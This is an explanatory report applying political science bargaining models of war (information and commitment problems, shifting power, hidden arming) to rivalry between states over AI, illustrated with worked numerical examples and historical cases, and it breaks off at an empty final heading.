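# How revealing a growing AI lead can prevent or provoke war

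## What are an information problem and a commitment problem?

States that compete over AI also watch each other's progress, because a large lead could turn into military and economic power. The bargaining theory of war, developed in political science, can help us assess whether this knowledge makes war less likely. It treats war as a failed negotiation, in which two states in a dispute miss a settlement that would have left both better off than fighting. According to Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, this view took shape in the mid-1990s and has since displaced an older one, in which a state went to war because it wanted something and expected victory to be worth the losses.

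In this theory, rational states might fail to reach the settlement for two main reasons. In an information problem, a state knows something about its strength or resolve that its rival does not, and has reason to misstate it. In a commitment problem, a state will later have the power and the motive to break a promise that is needed now to keep the peace. News about a rival's AI can affect either problem.

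In this report, the leading state is the one whose AI-based power is growing faster, and the lagging state is the one whose relative power is falling. The lagging state may still be the stronger of the two. Scholars of war, who mostly wrote before anyone worried about an AI race, call them rising and declining states.

### The bargaining range

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gave the modern statement of the puzzle of why states fight when their leaders know beforehand that war is costly. Whatever a war ends up deciding, both sides would have done better to agree on that outcome in advance and save the soldiers and the money. A full explanation of a war must therefore identify what stopped the two states from making a deal, as well as why a state expected to gain from fighting.

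A small calculation shows why a deal should exist. Suppose the two states dispute a prize worth 1, which they can divide in any proportion, and that the winner of a war would take all of it. The lagging state would win with probability 0.5, and war would cost each side the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize. Fighting is then worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to each state. The lagging state prefers any share above 0.4 to war. The leading state wants to keep at least 0.4, so it will concede up to 0.6. Any division that gives the lagging state between 0.4 and 0.6 is therefore better than war for both. These divisions make up the bargaining range, whose width, 0.2, is the sum of the two costs.

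The range still exists when power is unequal. If the lagging state's chance of winning were 0.3, the range would run from 0.2 to 0.4. Those deals would be worse for the lagging state, but it would still prefer them to fighting. The costs of war are measured relative to the value of what is at stake, so the range narrows as the stakes grow if the expected destruction stays the same.

Fearon's argument needs three assumptions, which Fearon considers mild. First, there is some true probability that each side would win, even if the states disagree about it. Second, leaders like a sure half of the prize at least as much as an even chance of getting all or none of it. Third, the prize is divisible. Fearon lists indivisible issues as another possible explanation for war, but gives them little weight because states can usually add side payments. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) points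 out that states could also always draw lots for the prize and avoid the losses of fighting, which leaves only the question of whether the loser would honor the draw.

### The information problem

Now suppose the lagging state overestimates its strength. Its true chance of winning is still 0.5, but it believes it has a 0.75 chance. It therefore values war at 0.65 and refuses anything less. The leading state knows the true odds and offers at most 0.6. They fight, although any share between 0.4 and 0.6 would have left both better off.

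The historian Geoffrey Blainey wrote that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength, and he blamed these disagreements on national moods and the evasion of reality. Fearon wanted an explanation that would hold even for clear-headed leaders. Two rational people with the same evidence should reach the same estimate, so if rational states disagree, at least one must have evidence that the other lacks. For instance, the leading state might have a weapon that its rival has never heard of.

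If the leading state told its rival the truth and was believed, the rival's estimate of its chance of winning would fall to 0.5, its minimum demand would fall from 0.65 to 0.4, and the bargaining range would reappear. But the leading state wants its rival to feel weak whether or not it is. If it could persuade the lagging state that its chance was only 0.3, the lagging state would settle for 0.2. A strong leading state and a bluffing one would therefore say the same thing, so the rival would learn nothing from it. Fearon proves a version of this for a model in which one state makes a demand and the other, which alone knows its own strength or resolve, can first announce anything it likes. If announcements carry no penalty and the first state does not pick its demands at random, the announcement changes neither the demand nor the risk of war.

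Fearon gives an example from July 1914. On 21 July, the Russian foreign minister accurately warned the German ambassador that Russia would not let Austria-Hungary threaten Serbia or take military measures against it. But German leaders knew that Russia would want to sound firm in any case. Three days earlier, Gottlieb von Jagow, the German secretary of state, had told Germany's ambassador in London to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg."

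A state can make its claims more credible by doing something that a weaker or less determined state would not want to do, such as mobilizing troops or making a public pledge that would be politically damaging to break. Some of these signals work because they raise the risk of war, which a determined state is more willing to accept. A state may therefore rationally run a real risk of war in order to be believed.

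Or it could show its rival the evidence, if it can do so without losing its advantage. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win. Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at even, provided that it attacked at once. The two estimates add up to far more than 1, as 0.75 and 0.5 do in the calculation above. Japan had the better intelligence service, and it knew how much a decade of reform and training had improved its army, which outsiders had hardly seen fight. Fearon reports that almost all historians who have studied the case closely think the Japanese government would have compromised if Russia had been willing to. But Russia was sure of its superiority and offered little. The Russians had no reason to believe Japan if it just said its army was good, and Japan would have made winning less likely by explaining how it planned to win.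 Lake and Wan argue that, in general, disclosing a battle plan might convince the likely loser to concede but would also destroy the advantage the plan gave.

Hidden resolve can cause war just as hidden strength can, even when the states agree about the odds. Suppose both know the odds are even, but the leading state is unsure whether war would cost its rival 0.1 or 0.3. The rival would accept an offer of 0.4 in either case, leaving the leading state with 0.6. An offer of 0.2 leaves the leading state with 0.8 if the rival's cost is high, but brings war, worth 0.4 to the leading state, if the cost is low. If the leading state thinks the high cost is three times as likely as the low one, the lower offer is worth 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7 on average. Because 0.7 is more than 0.6, a rational state makes the lower offer and accepts a one-in-four chance of war. A better negotiating format will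 not reliably solve this kind of problem. Baliga and Sjöström (2024) conclude that when states have unequal information about the balance of power, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace.

It is less clear how often secrets about strength cause wars than how they could. If they often did, leaders in a crisis should sometimes take a rival's stubbornness as a sign that the rival is stronger than they had thought. Fearon knew of no clear instance of this, although leaders often revise their views of a rival's *willingness* to fight. Perhaps analysts in different capitals draw different conclusions from similar facts about technology and tactics because the facts are hard to interpret. Fearon treats such disagreement as a failure of full rationality, and Lake and Wan say that critics challenge the whole theory mainly over whether leaders are rational. These disagreements would also limit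 what disclosure can achieve, because two governments could share every fact about an AI system and still disagree about what it would do in a war.

### The commitment problem

War can also break out between states that have no secrets from each other. In this case, both know that the odds today are even, what war would cost, and that the leading state will be much stronger in a few years. They can easily find a division that suits them now, but the lagging state must also live with later divisions. Once the leading state is stronger, it can demand more, because war will have become a worse alternative for its rival. It can promise today not to do so, but no authority above the two states can enforce that promise, and it will want the better deal when the time comes. The lagging state foresees this. If the decline it expects is large enough relative to the cost of war, it does better by fighting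 at today's odds than by accepting the peace it would get later.

In this argument, the lagging state fears the terms it will have to accept, whether or not it also fears an attack. Fearon illustrates this with the Gulf War of 1991. Had Iraq gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States next. On Fearon's reading, the United States and its allies fought to stop Iraq from gaining a hold over oil supplies that would have given it leverage for years. The promise is worthless even if neither state is greedy, both understand each other's motives perfectly, and both want to avoid a war.

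Shared knowledge even contributes to the problem, because a lagging state that did not see the shift coming would have no reason to fight over it. Blainey's rule that states fight when they disagree about power fails here, since these two states fight partly because they agree that power is shifting.

Powell also argues that missing information cannot fully explain war. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years. Ignorance may explain how such a war starts, but after a few years of fighting the two sides usually know each other's capabilities and tactics well, so something else must keep them fighting. Powell proposes that it is their inability to make binding promises while power shifts.

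### Preventive and preemptive war

A preventive war is one that a state starts now to avoid facing a stronger rival later. Fearon uses the commitment problem just described to explain why rational states fight such wars. He considers the preventive motive common in history but seldom sufficient to cause a war without another factor, such as private information.

A preemptive war develops over a shorter time frame. A state attacks because whoever strikes first has better odds and it cannot trust its rival to hold back. This can happen even if neither side's power is growing. Fearon compares the two states to gunslingers with no sheriff to restrain them. Each would rather live quietly than duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back.

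With the same prize and costs, suppose the attacker wins with probability 0.65, whichever state it is. Striking first is then worth 0.55 to each state, and a prize worth 1 cannot be divided to give both that much. If the attacker's chance is only 0.55, each side needs at least 0.45 to stay at peace, and the range of deals both would accept shrinks from 0.4–0.6 to 0.45–0.55. Fearon finds this milder case more realistic. The European powers of 1914 believed strongly in the advantage of striking first, yet they had been at peace with the same military technology before that July. More plausibly, a first-strike advantage narrows the range of acceptable deals without eliminating it, making other obstacles to a deal harder to overcome.

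### When the news is that a rival is pulling ahead

Both mechanisms appear in writing about AI. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers, Sarah Kreps argues that the dangers come largely from a long period of ambiguity before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, when states are more likely to miscalculate. This is an information problem, which implies that clearer knowledge would help. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies both of Fearon's causes to the period before one state develops superintelligence, and puts more weight on commitment. The post calls the resulting war pre-emptive, though Fearon's term for a war to stop a rival from developing superintelligence would be preventive.

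Learning more about a rival can make war more likely. Powell's example is Britain in the 1930s, which did not know how much Hitler wanted and made concessions in the hope that they would be enough. As Britain learned more, it became more certain that nothing it was willing to give would satisfy him, and war became more likely. However, Britain was learning about Germany's aims, while evidence about a rival's AI would concern current and future power.

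In the earlier example, the lagging state wrongly puts its chance of winning at 0.75. Credible evidence about the leading state's AI could correct that estimate to 0.5 and make possible a bargain that neither side could see before. But the same evidence might also show that the leading state's AI lead is growing, so that the lagging state's chance of winning will be far lower in a few years. That would give the lagging state a reason to fight while the odds are still even.

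## How large and how fast must a power shift be to cause war?

A lagging state that expects to decline may still choose peace. The leading state has good reason to offer it concessions to avoid a war, because war would destroy things the leading state could otherwise keep. Whether it can offer enough depends on how far and how fast the lagging state's chance of winning will fall. Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, worked out when no concession can be large enough.

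### Paying a rival not to fight

Powell replaces the single prize of the earlier example with a flow of benefits that the two states divide each period. Either state can go to war at any time. War destroys part of the flow, and the winner takes all the rest from then on, so fighting locks in each side's expected share at the current odds of winning. Neither state can commit to a future division.

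To prevent a war, the leading state can hand over all of today's flow of benefits. It can also promise a share of later flows, but that promise is credible only if it leaves the leading state with at least as much as it could get by fighting once it is stronger. The lagging state fights now if it would get more by fighting than from today's flow plus the credible share of later ones, even though a binding agreement would have been better for both states.

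Powell found the same structure outside international politics. In Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's account of coups, a rich elite seizes power during an economic crisis because the poor majority cannot promise to keep taxes low after the crisis. In Fearon's account of long civil wars, rebels fight while the government is temporarily weak because they expect it to take back its concessions when it recovers.

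### A worked example

The following example is simpler than Powell's general model. The flow is worth 1 in each period. The winner of a war keeps it forever, and the war reduces each state's payoff by 0.1 per period from then on. Both states value a benefit one period later at 0.9 of the same benefit now, so the flow, starting today, is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The leading state makes all the offers, so it never gives its rival more than is needed to prevent a war. The lagging state's chance of winning is 0.5 today.

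War today would give the lagging state 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 per period, or 4 in total. Suppose its chance of winning will fall by 0.12 next period, to 0.38, and then stay there. From then on the leading state will offer it only 0.28 per period, which will be worth 2.8 in total next period and is worth 2.52 today. To make peace as good as war, the leading state would have to give it 4 − 2.52 = 1.48 now. But only 1 is available to divide this period, so the lagging state fights.

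Now suppose the same decline comes in three steps of 0.04. The leading state can keep the peace by giving the lagging state 0.76 of the flow in the first period, 0.72 in the second and 0.68 in the third. The lagging state ends up just as weak as in the previous example, with 0.28 per period, but it never gains by fighting.

A general formula follows from comparing war now with war one period later. Next period, the leading state will offer its rival exactly what fighting would be worth by then, so waiting for that offer is as good as waiting to fight. Let p be the lagging state's chance of winning today, Δ the coming fall in that chance, c the cost of war per period and δ the discount factor, which is 0.9 in the example. By waiting, the lagging state can get the whole flow for one period instead of p − c, a gain of at most 1 − p + c. It then loses Δ in every later period, which is worth δΔ/(1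 − δ) today. It therefore fights if

Δ > ((1 − δ)/δ)(1 − p + c).

With the numbers above, the threshold is about 0.067. The single fall of 0.12 exceeds it, but a step of 0.04 does not. (The threshold rises slightly as p falls, so the second and third steps are also safe.)

This war leaves each state with 4, while an even split forever would give each 5. The leading state would willingly pay the 1.48, since it would still have 6 over the long run, but most of its wealth lies in the future and it cannot hand that over today. Powell describes this as a kind of liquidity constraint in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*. Loans or foreign aid could ease it by letting the side that is weak today pay more now. An economic slump makes it worse, because there is less to hand over.

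### When war is unavoidable

The illustration gives all the bargaining power to the leading state, which makes war more likely. Powell looked for a condition under which fighting would be unavoidable however the two states bargained. This requires the opposite assumption, that the lagging state might receive everything the two of them save by keeping the peace later on. Powell gives the condition in the 2006 article as

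δM₁(t + 1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)].

Here M₁(t) and M₂(t) are what the leading and lagging states can each secure by fighting in period t, and B is the value of the entire flow. The left side is how much the leading state's power grows from one period to the next. The right side is the bargaining surplus, or what the two states together save by not fighting. Bargaining must break down if the growth exceeds the surplus.

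In the illustration, B is 10 and each state can secure 4, so the surplus is 2. To meet Powell's condition, the lagging state's chance of winning would have to fall by about 0.267 in one period, four times the 0.067 that the simple formula requires. Between those two values, the outcome depends on which state receives the savings from avoiding war. The fall of 0.12 caused a war when the leading state kept all the savings. If the lagging state could count on receiving them, peace would be worth up to 5.32 to it, compared with 4 from war, so it would not fight.

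Bargaining power also determines how much the cost of war deters the lagging state. If the cost to each side doubles to 0.2 per period, the threshold in Powell's condition rises from 0.267 to 0.478, but the threshold in the simple condition rises only from 0.067 to 0.078. A leading state that makes all the offers will respond to the higher cost of war by offering the lagging state less, so the lagging state has little more to lose by fighting than before.

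### Slow shifts that keep going

Krainin (2015) disputes this reasoning's implication that a gradually growing lead is fairly safe, arguing that a relatively slow shift in power can also cause a preventive war if it persists. The war may come only after a delay. The argument connects the bargaining models to power transition theory, an older approach that emphasizes long-term changes in relative power.

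The disagreement comes from how many periods one compares. Powell's condition compares each period only with the next, so it can miss a shift that is small at every step but large in total. Suppose the lagging state's chance of winning falls by 0.03 per period for ten periods, from 0.5 to 0.2. No single step comes close to meeting Powell's condition. But suppose also that both states value a benefit one period later at 0.99 of its value now, rather than 0.9. War today is then worth 40 to the lagging state. The most the leading state could offer is the entire flow for ten periods, followed by the most it could credibly promise after that. Peace on those terms would be worth only about 36.7 to the lagging state, so no sequence of payments can prevent war.

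With a discount factor of 0.9, the same decline could pass peacefully, because ten periods of generous concessions would outweigh a distant loss. Slow shifts are therefore dangerous if states care enough about the distant future relative to what they can receive in the meantime. This is also true in the simple formula. With a discount factor of 0.95, its threshold falls to about 0.032, so the first of the three 0.04 steps is enough to start a war.

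The illustration can also produce a delayed war if the shift speeds up. If the discount factor is again 0.9 and a fall of 0.04 is followed by a fall of 0.12, the leading state can keep the peace in the first period but not in the second. Both states know from the beginning that they will fight, but both still prefer to wait.

### Do shifts this large happen?

Powell was not sure that real power shifts are large and fast enough to cause war. Differences in economic growth seemed to change military power too slowly, although Powell also thought it very hard to choose realistic numbers for such simple models. A declining state can often reduce the effect of the shift by spending more on its military. The models also treat the shift as something that happens to the two states, and leave out shifts that a state chooses.

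According to Powell, the strongest statistical evidence for the mechanism comes from American state politics, where a party that expects to lose control has reason to limit what its successor can do. Rui de Figueiredo studied why states gave their governors a line-item veto, the power to strike individual items from a budget. Fiscal conservatives were more likely to propose one when they were politically weak and could not expect to stay in power.

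A few seats can transfer a great deal of power in a legislature because the rules give special rights to the majority. Rival armies have no such rules, and Powell concedes that it is much less clear what would make power shift so fast between them. One possibility is that a third party changes sides. Fearon and David Laitin examined 30 civil wars randomly selected from 139 and found that changes in foreign support for one side were associated with the end of the fighting, and that most of these changes did not result from events in the war itself.

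### First strikes, territory and the price of deterrence

Powell shows that the same condition applies to preemptive war, so large shifts are easier to find if one also counts the advantage of attacking first. A state that negotiates instead of attacking gives its rival the chance to strike first. In the earlier example, the attacker won with probability 0.65, so a state that holds back might see its own chance of winning drop from 0.65 to 0.35. This drop of 0.3 is larger than the 0.2 that the two states would save by avoiding war, so bargaining fails. If the attacker's chance is only 0.55, the drop is 0.1 and a deal is still possible.

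Even in the first case, both states would rather draw lots for the prize than fight, just as they would if the prize could not be divided. But a state that trusted an agreement to draw lots would be exposed to a surprise attack.

The mechanism also covers disputes over sources of power, such as Czechoslovakia in 1938 or the Golan Heights in 1967. If giving up a strategic position would worsen a state's odds in a later war enough, the state may prefer to fight while it still holds the position.

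Powell describes another commitment problem that can cause war without a power shift. Most bargaining models count the cost of fighting but ignore the cost of the weapons that deter an attack. Suppose that a war would destroy 20% of two states' combined resources, while deterrence takes 24% of them in every period. If both states are very patient, at least one would do better to attack, in the hope of eliminating its rival and no longer having to pay for deterrence. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely "would either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government." Powell notes that Eisenhower apparently believed deterrence would work. An arms race could therefore lead to war because of its cost, even if neither side pulled ahead.

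### Why some wars last

Powell objects that long wars continue after the secrets that led to them have been revealed. His evidence comes mainly from civil wars, a quarter of which last at least ten years and a tenth of which last more than 25.

Powell also objects that in the standard information models, a state that knows everything about its rival always prefers to make whatever concessions will satisfy its rival, because war would leave it with even less. These models therefore cannot explain a case like Britain's in the 1930s, where better knowledge of Hitler made war more likely.

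The case against private information as an explanation for war is weaker for wars between states. By Powell's own figures, the 78 interstate wars fought between 1816 and 1985 lasted about fifteen months on average, and only six lasted five years or more. States could plausibly keep secrets from each other through a fifteen-month war. Theorists have also built models in which private information delays agreement for a long time. In the later chapter, Powell calls the emphasis on commitment a research "bet" that rests on limited evidence.

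### How a war over shifting power can end

If two states fight because neither can trust the other's promises, as the commitment explanation holds, it is not obvious how they could stop before one destroys the other. Yet *The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev, 2007) counts 104 interstate wars between 1816 and 1991, of which 67 (64%) ended short of total military victory. If the states in those wars could make peace while the commitment problem remained, it is hard to see how that problem could have caused the wars.

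Leventoğlu and Slantchev model two states that fight a series of battles and can negotiate before each one. A state that stops fighting exposes itself to a surprise attack, so peace will last only if each side expects such an attack to bring further costly fighting. At first both states are rich, and a surprise attack could win a great deal. Surprise remains just as effective as the war goes on, but each battle destroys resources and leaves less to win. Eventually the threat of a few more battles is enough to deter both sides from attacking.

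In the main example, each state starts with 30 units of resources, and they dispute a prize worth 12. Each side loses 1 unit per battle, and each battle has an 18% chance of making one of them collapse. If neither has collapsed after twelve battles, they make peace. By then their combined resources, including the prize, have fallen from 72 to 48. An even split gives each state 24, less than the 30 it could have kept by giving up the prize at the start.

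Even fully rational states cannot avoid this waste. For the first five periods, even threatening to fight to the finish would not deter a surprise attack. From the sixth period the threat would be strong enough, but neither side would believe it, because both know they would settle at the next good opportunity. The prospect of an early peace therefore prolongs the war. Leventoğlu and Slantchev suggest that this could be a particular problem for democracies, if voters will tolerate only short wars.

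In this example, the two states reach the settlement only about 9% of the time, because one of them usually collapses before they have fought twelve battles. The power shift in the model also comes from surprise attacks rather than from one state's growth. Leventoğlu and Slantchev expect their result to apply more broadly because the underlying mechanism is the same. But a war meant to stop a rival's growth might destroy much of what the two states were fighting over and still leave the rival able to grow.

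In *Persistent Fighting and Shifting Power*, Powell (2012) models fighting between rival factions within a state as a way to hold off an adverse shift in power. The factions fight when power is shifting rapidly. The fighting often ends in a negotiated settlement, but it sometimes starts again. If the same holds between states, a preventive war that only delayed the leading state's AI progress might have to be fought more than once.

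## What happens when rivals cannot see each other arming?

In Powell's models, power shifts whether or not either state wants it to. But many real shifts begin with a choice, such as building a nuclear weapon, and a government that expects an attack in response may choose not to build one. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2013) studies shifts of this kind. In Monteiro's summary, economic growth can produce a large and rapid shift, but most such shifts come from military investment. Whether war follows then depends largely on whether the other state can see the investment in time.

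### The order of moves

The basic model has two periods. In each, two states divide benefits worth 1. Only one state can arm. Debs and Monteiro call it the target, T, because its rival, D, might attack it. T corresponds to the leading state, although its power grows only if it chooses to arm. D corresponds to the lagging state but may well be stronger at the start.

The first period has three steps:

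1. The leading state decides whether to invest in a new weapon. The investment costs k, and the weapon will not be ready until the second period.
2. The lagging state looks for evidence. If its rival has invested, it finds proof with probability p_s. If its rival has not invested, it finds nothing. There are no false alarms, but finding nothing does not prove that there was nothing to find.
3. The lagging state either attacks or offers its rival a share of the period's benefits. The rival can accept the offer or fight.

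An attack at the third step stops the program. Otherwise, any investment takes effect in the second period, when the two states bargain again at the new odds.

Let w_T(0) be what the leading state would get on average, after the costs of war, by fighting over one period's benefits without the weapon. With the weapon it would get w_T(1). The lagging state would get w_D(0) by fighting a rival that does not have the weapon. Since the lagging state makes the offers, it gives its rival only as much as the rival could get by fighting. The weapon therefore raises the leading state's share in the second period from w_T(0) to w_T(1). With δ again as the discount factor, arming is not worth its cost if

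δ[w_T(1) − w_T(0)] ≤ k.

The left side is the present value of the larger share, and the right side is what the leading state gives up to get it. When this condition holds, the leading state does not arm and there is peace, no matter how little its rival can see.

The lagging state makes a similar comparison. It loses exactly what its rival gains from the weapon. Attacking costs it 1 − w_T(0) − w_D(0), which is everything that the fighting wastes, because in peacetime it would have kept all of that for itself. It will therefore tolerate a program that it knows about if

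δ[w_T(1) − w_T(0)] ≤ 1 − w_T(0) − w_D(0).

Suppose the weapon would raise the leading state's chance of winning a war from 0.3 to 0.7. War lowers each side's payoff by 0.1, the discount factor is 0.9, and the weapon costs 0.09. The leading state's payoff from war is then w_T(0) = 0.2 without the weapon and w_T(1) = 0.6 with it, while the lagging state's payoff from war before the weapon is built is w_D(0) = 0.6. The weapon is worth 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 to the leading state, four times its cost. The lagging state would lose 0.2 by attacking and 0.36 by letting its rival finish the weapon, so it would rather attack.

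### When the lagging state can see the program

If the lagging state always detects an investment, the leading state knows that arming would provoke an attack before the weapon was ready. It would spend 0.09 for nothing, so it does not arm. The lagging state sees no program and offers the usual 0.2, and both periods pass peacefully.

A state may arm even when its rival can see it. If the weapon would raise the leading state's chance of winning only to 0.5, it would be worth 0.18, which is twice its price but less than the 0.2 that would be lost in an attack. The leading state would arm openly, and its rival would accept the result. Perfect visibility thus brings peace whatever the size of the shift in power, but it prevents arming only when the shift is large enough that the rival would attack to stop it.

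### When a program can escape notice

Deterrence can survive some gaps in detection. Suppose the lagging state attacks only when it finds proof. The leading state then keeps its weapon with probability 1 − p_s, so it will not arm if

(1 − p_s)δ[w_T(1) − w_T(0)] ≤ k.

In the example, this requires the lagging state to detect at least 75% of programs. A cheaper weapon requires better detection. If the weapon cost 0.018 instead of 0.09, the lagging state would have to detect 95%.

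Now suppose that the lagging state detects only half of its rival's attempts to arm. If it took a lack of evidence to mean that the leading state was not arming, the leading state could invest 0.09 for an even chance of gaining 0.36, and would be tempted to arm in secret and present its rival with a finished weapon. But if the lagging state expected this, it would attack even without evidence. The leading state would then have no reason to arm, which would leave its rival with no reason to attack.

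The only equilibrium is one in which neither state can be sure what the other will do. Debs and Monteiro find the probabilities at which each is indifferent between its two options. The leading state arms with probability

q* = 1 / (p_s + (1 − p_s)G/C),

where G is the value of the weapon, 0.36 in the example, and C is the cost of an attack, 0.2. If the lagging state finds nothing, it keeps the peace with probability

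r* = k / [(1 − p_s)G].

The probabilities can describe each government's uncertainty about a decision that the other makes for its own reasons, so they do not imply that governments choose at random.

In the example, q* is 5/7, or about 0.71, and r* is 0.5. Suppose 28 pairs of states are in this position. In 20 of them the leading state arms, and in eight it does not. The lagging states detect ten of the 20 programs and attack in each case. In the other 18 pairs the lagging state finds nothing, though ten of those rivals are arming. The chance of a hidden program is therefore about 56%, which leaves the lagging state indifferent between attacking and keeping the peace. Half of these 18 lagging states attack, hitting five states that are arming and four that are not. In all, 19 of the 28 pairs go to war, or 68%, and about one war in five is against a state that was not arming.

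The same formulas show what better detection would do, with everything else in the example unchanged:

| Chance of detecting a program | Chance that the leading state arms | Chance of war | Share of wars that hit a state that is not arming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56% | 75% | 44% |
| 25% | 63% | 72% | 35% |
| 50% | 71% | 68% | 21% |
| 70% | 81% | 64% | 5% |
| 75% or more | 0% | 0% | no wars |

Debs and Monteiro prove that better detection makes both war and mistaken attacks less likely. In this example, most of the benefit comes at a threshold. Raising the chance of detection from zero to 70% lowers the chance of war by only 11 percentage points, while the last five points before the threshold eliminate it. Below the threshold, arming becomes more common as detection improves. This is because finding nothing becomes more reassuring, so the lagging state would stop attacking without evidence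 unless hidden programs were also more common.

The leading state gains nothing from this secrecy on average. Over the two periods it expects 0.38 in every row of the table, the same as if it could never arm. The lagging state gets 1.32 in the rows with war and 1.52 in the last row, so it alone loses from the uncertainty, though this result depends on the lagging state making all the offers. The leading state would lose nothing by letting its rival see everything, but as long as its rival cannot see, it cannot prove that it is not arming.

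### Why effective attacks hit more innocent states

Debs and Monteiro show that a lagging state makes more mistakes when it has a more effective way of attacking. This result comes from a longer version of the model, in which the two states meet indefinitely. A finished weapon lasts forever, while a preventive war stops the leading state from arming for N periods, after which it can try again. A larger N means a more effective attack.

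The lagging state has reason to attack on weaker suspicion when an attack would give it many years of safety. The leading state must therefore arm less often, or its rival would attack every time. But the lagging state must still attack almost as often when it finds no sign of arming, or the leading state would arm every time. So the attacks continue even though the programs that could justify them become rare.

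Suppose the weapon would raise the leading state's payoff from war by 0.2 in every later period, and building it lowers that state's payoff by 0.2. A war lowers the two states' combined payoff by 0.2, the discount factor is 0.9, and the lagging state detects half of all programs. If an attack prevents arming for two periods, the leading state arms 12% of the time, and 86% of attacks hit a state that is not arming. If an attack prevents arming for nine periods, the leading state arms only 4% of the time, and 96% of attacks hit a state that is not arming. The chance of war when the leading state is free to arm barely changes, falling from 79% to 78%. Debs and Monteiro use their theory to explain the US invasion of Iraq in 2003.

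The lagging state could instead try to pay its rival not to arm. But an attack also prevents arming, and the lagging state would owe nothing afterward. If an attack gave it two periods of safety (N = 2), the leading state would need about 0.074 per period on top of its usual share to give up secret arming, but the lagging state would pay at most about 0.066 before attacking became the better option. If an attack gave it only one period of safety, it would pay up to 0.095, and the two could make a deal. A more effective attack thus makes a peaceful bargain harder to reach. Debs and Monteiro prove that such a bargain can be impossible even when both states care a great deal about the future.

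### States that make their own secrets

In Debs and Monteiro's model, only one state can arm, and its rival's chance of detecting this is fixed. Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, let both states arm and ask why either would want to keep the other uncertain about its military strength. Both states start with the same information. Each invests in its military without seeing what the other has bought, and then they bargain. If they fail to agree, they fight, and each side's payoff depends on what both have bought.

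Suppose two states held arms at levels that guaranteed a settlement. Either one could secretly skip its purchases and save the money, since its rival would not notice and would still make the same offer. Jackson and Morelli describe this as the reason lasting peace fails in Meirowitz and Sartori's model. If both states disarmed, one that secretly armed could gain from an easy war if the spoils outweighed the costs of fighting. No predictable level of arms is stable, so each state keeps its rival uncertain about how strong it is. A well-armed state will then sometimes receive an offer that only a weak one would accept, and it will fight.

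Fearon's information problem begins with one state already knowing something that its rival does not. Meirowitz and Sartori argue that states have good reasons to create this ignorance themselves, and that they risk war by doing so. Their result holds for a large class of bargaining procedures, so it does not depend on who makes the offers. They also use this result to explain why governments spend so much on military secrecy and why they often disagree about the balance of power.

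Lasting peace is still possible if war is so costly that a state would not gain even by attacking an unarmed rival, because the state then has no use for a secret arsenal. *The Reasons for Wars*, a survey of the theory, reports that this holds even when states choose their own arms (Jackson and Morelli 2009).

### When states see the arms too late

To solve this problem, states must see each other's arms early enough. *Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars* (Jackson and Morelli, 2009) models two states that simultaneously decide how much of their resources to spend on arms. Each then sees exactly what the other has and decides whether to attack. If neither attacks, they choose their arms again in the next period. In the basic version, they cannot make binding agreements to avoid a war.

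The outcome depends on the cost of war. Suppose each state values the next period half as much as the present one, a winner takes half of the loser's future resources, and the loser keeps nothing. If a war would cost each state more than half of one period's resources, both can remain unarmed and at peace. If it would cost less than an eighth, they may each spend 37.5% of their resources on arms and fight immediately, though they are evenly matched. By fighting, they avoid paying for arms in every later period, as in Powell's argument about the price of deterrence.

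Between these two levels, the states choose their arms unpredictably, and war breaks out with some probability in each period. If both were heavily armed, neither would want to attack, so either could save money by arming a little less. But if both kept cutting their arms, one could arm heavily and take advantage of the other's weakness. Jackson and Morelli mention that the randomness could also represent differences between countries, with each country holding to one level of arms.

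They show that three kinds of armament must appear in this middle range. "Doves" arm lightly, never attack and are sometimes attacked. "Hawks" arm heavily enough to attack doves, and nobody attacks them. "Deterrents" arm enough to discourage at least some hawks, although they would do better with fewer arms if they faced only weaker rivals. Doves and hawks could not coexist without deterrents. If being a hawk were worthwhile against doves, it would be even more worthwhile against other hawks, because it would also avoid the damage of a war. Every state would then want to be a hawk. Deterrents prevent this by leaving hawks with fewer easy victims.

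In a simplified version with three levels of arms, war becomes less likely when a hawk is more certain to defeat a dove, because fewer states are then willing to be doves and more choose to be deterrents. Jackson and Morelli also consider states that can sometimes make a binding settlement after they have armed. There are then fewer wars overall, but more states become hawks and fewer become deterrents. Hawks gain nothing from a settlement, because the payment only leaves them as well off as a war would. Doves gain because they can buy off a hawk instead of fighting it. Being a dove would then be the better choice unless doves met hawks more often, so the share of hawks has to rise. War is therefore more likely than before when no settlement is available. Jackson and Morelli find a similar pattern in data on wars and armaments from 1816 to 2000.

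Seeing the other side's arms does not ensure peace in Jackson and Morelli's model, because each state has already fixed its own arms by the time it looks. In Powell's earlier model, published in 1993, the states take turns. Each knows that its rival can respond before its own next chance to arm, so both arm enough to deter an attack, and neither goes to war. Jackson and Morelli attribute the difference to timing. Unless war is too costly to be worthwhile, peace in their model requires either an enforceable settlement or an improbable coincidence in which war and peace are worth exactly the same to both states.

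In both of these models, arms do not carry over from one period to the next. Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, objects that this fits a yearly decision about how many soldiers to employ better than it fits a growing arsenal. In Fearon's own model, arms accumulate, and each state can add one unit per period. An attacker wins if it has at least m times as many units as its rival. Two similar states will either fight at the outset or build until neither could win by adding one unit while the other added none.

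If an attacker needs three times as many arms as its rival to win, one unit each is enough for peace, because a state that secretly builds a second has only twice as many. If an attacker needs one and a half times as many, each state must have three units. At two units each, a state that secretly built a third could attack and win, but at three each, a fourth would not be enough. If a state could add two units before its rival noticed, each would need five. In this model, poor monitoring therefore need not lead to war if both states can afford enough arms to withstand a secret build-up. If arming to that level would cost too much, they fight at the beginning instead.

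### Shifts that are still a choice

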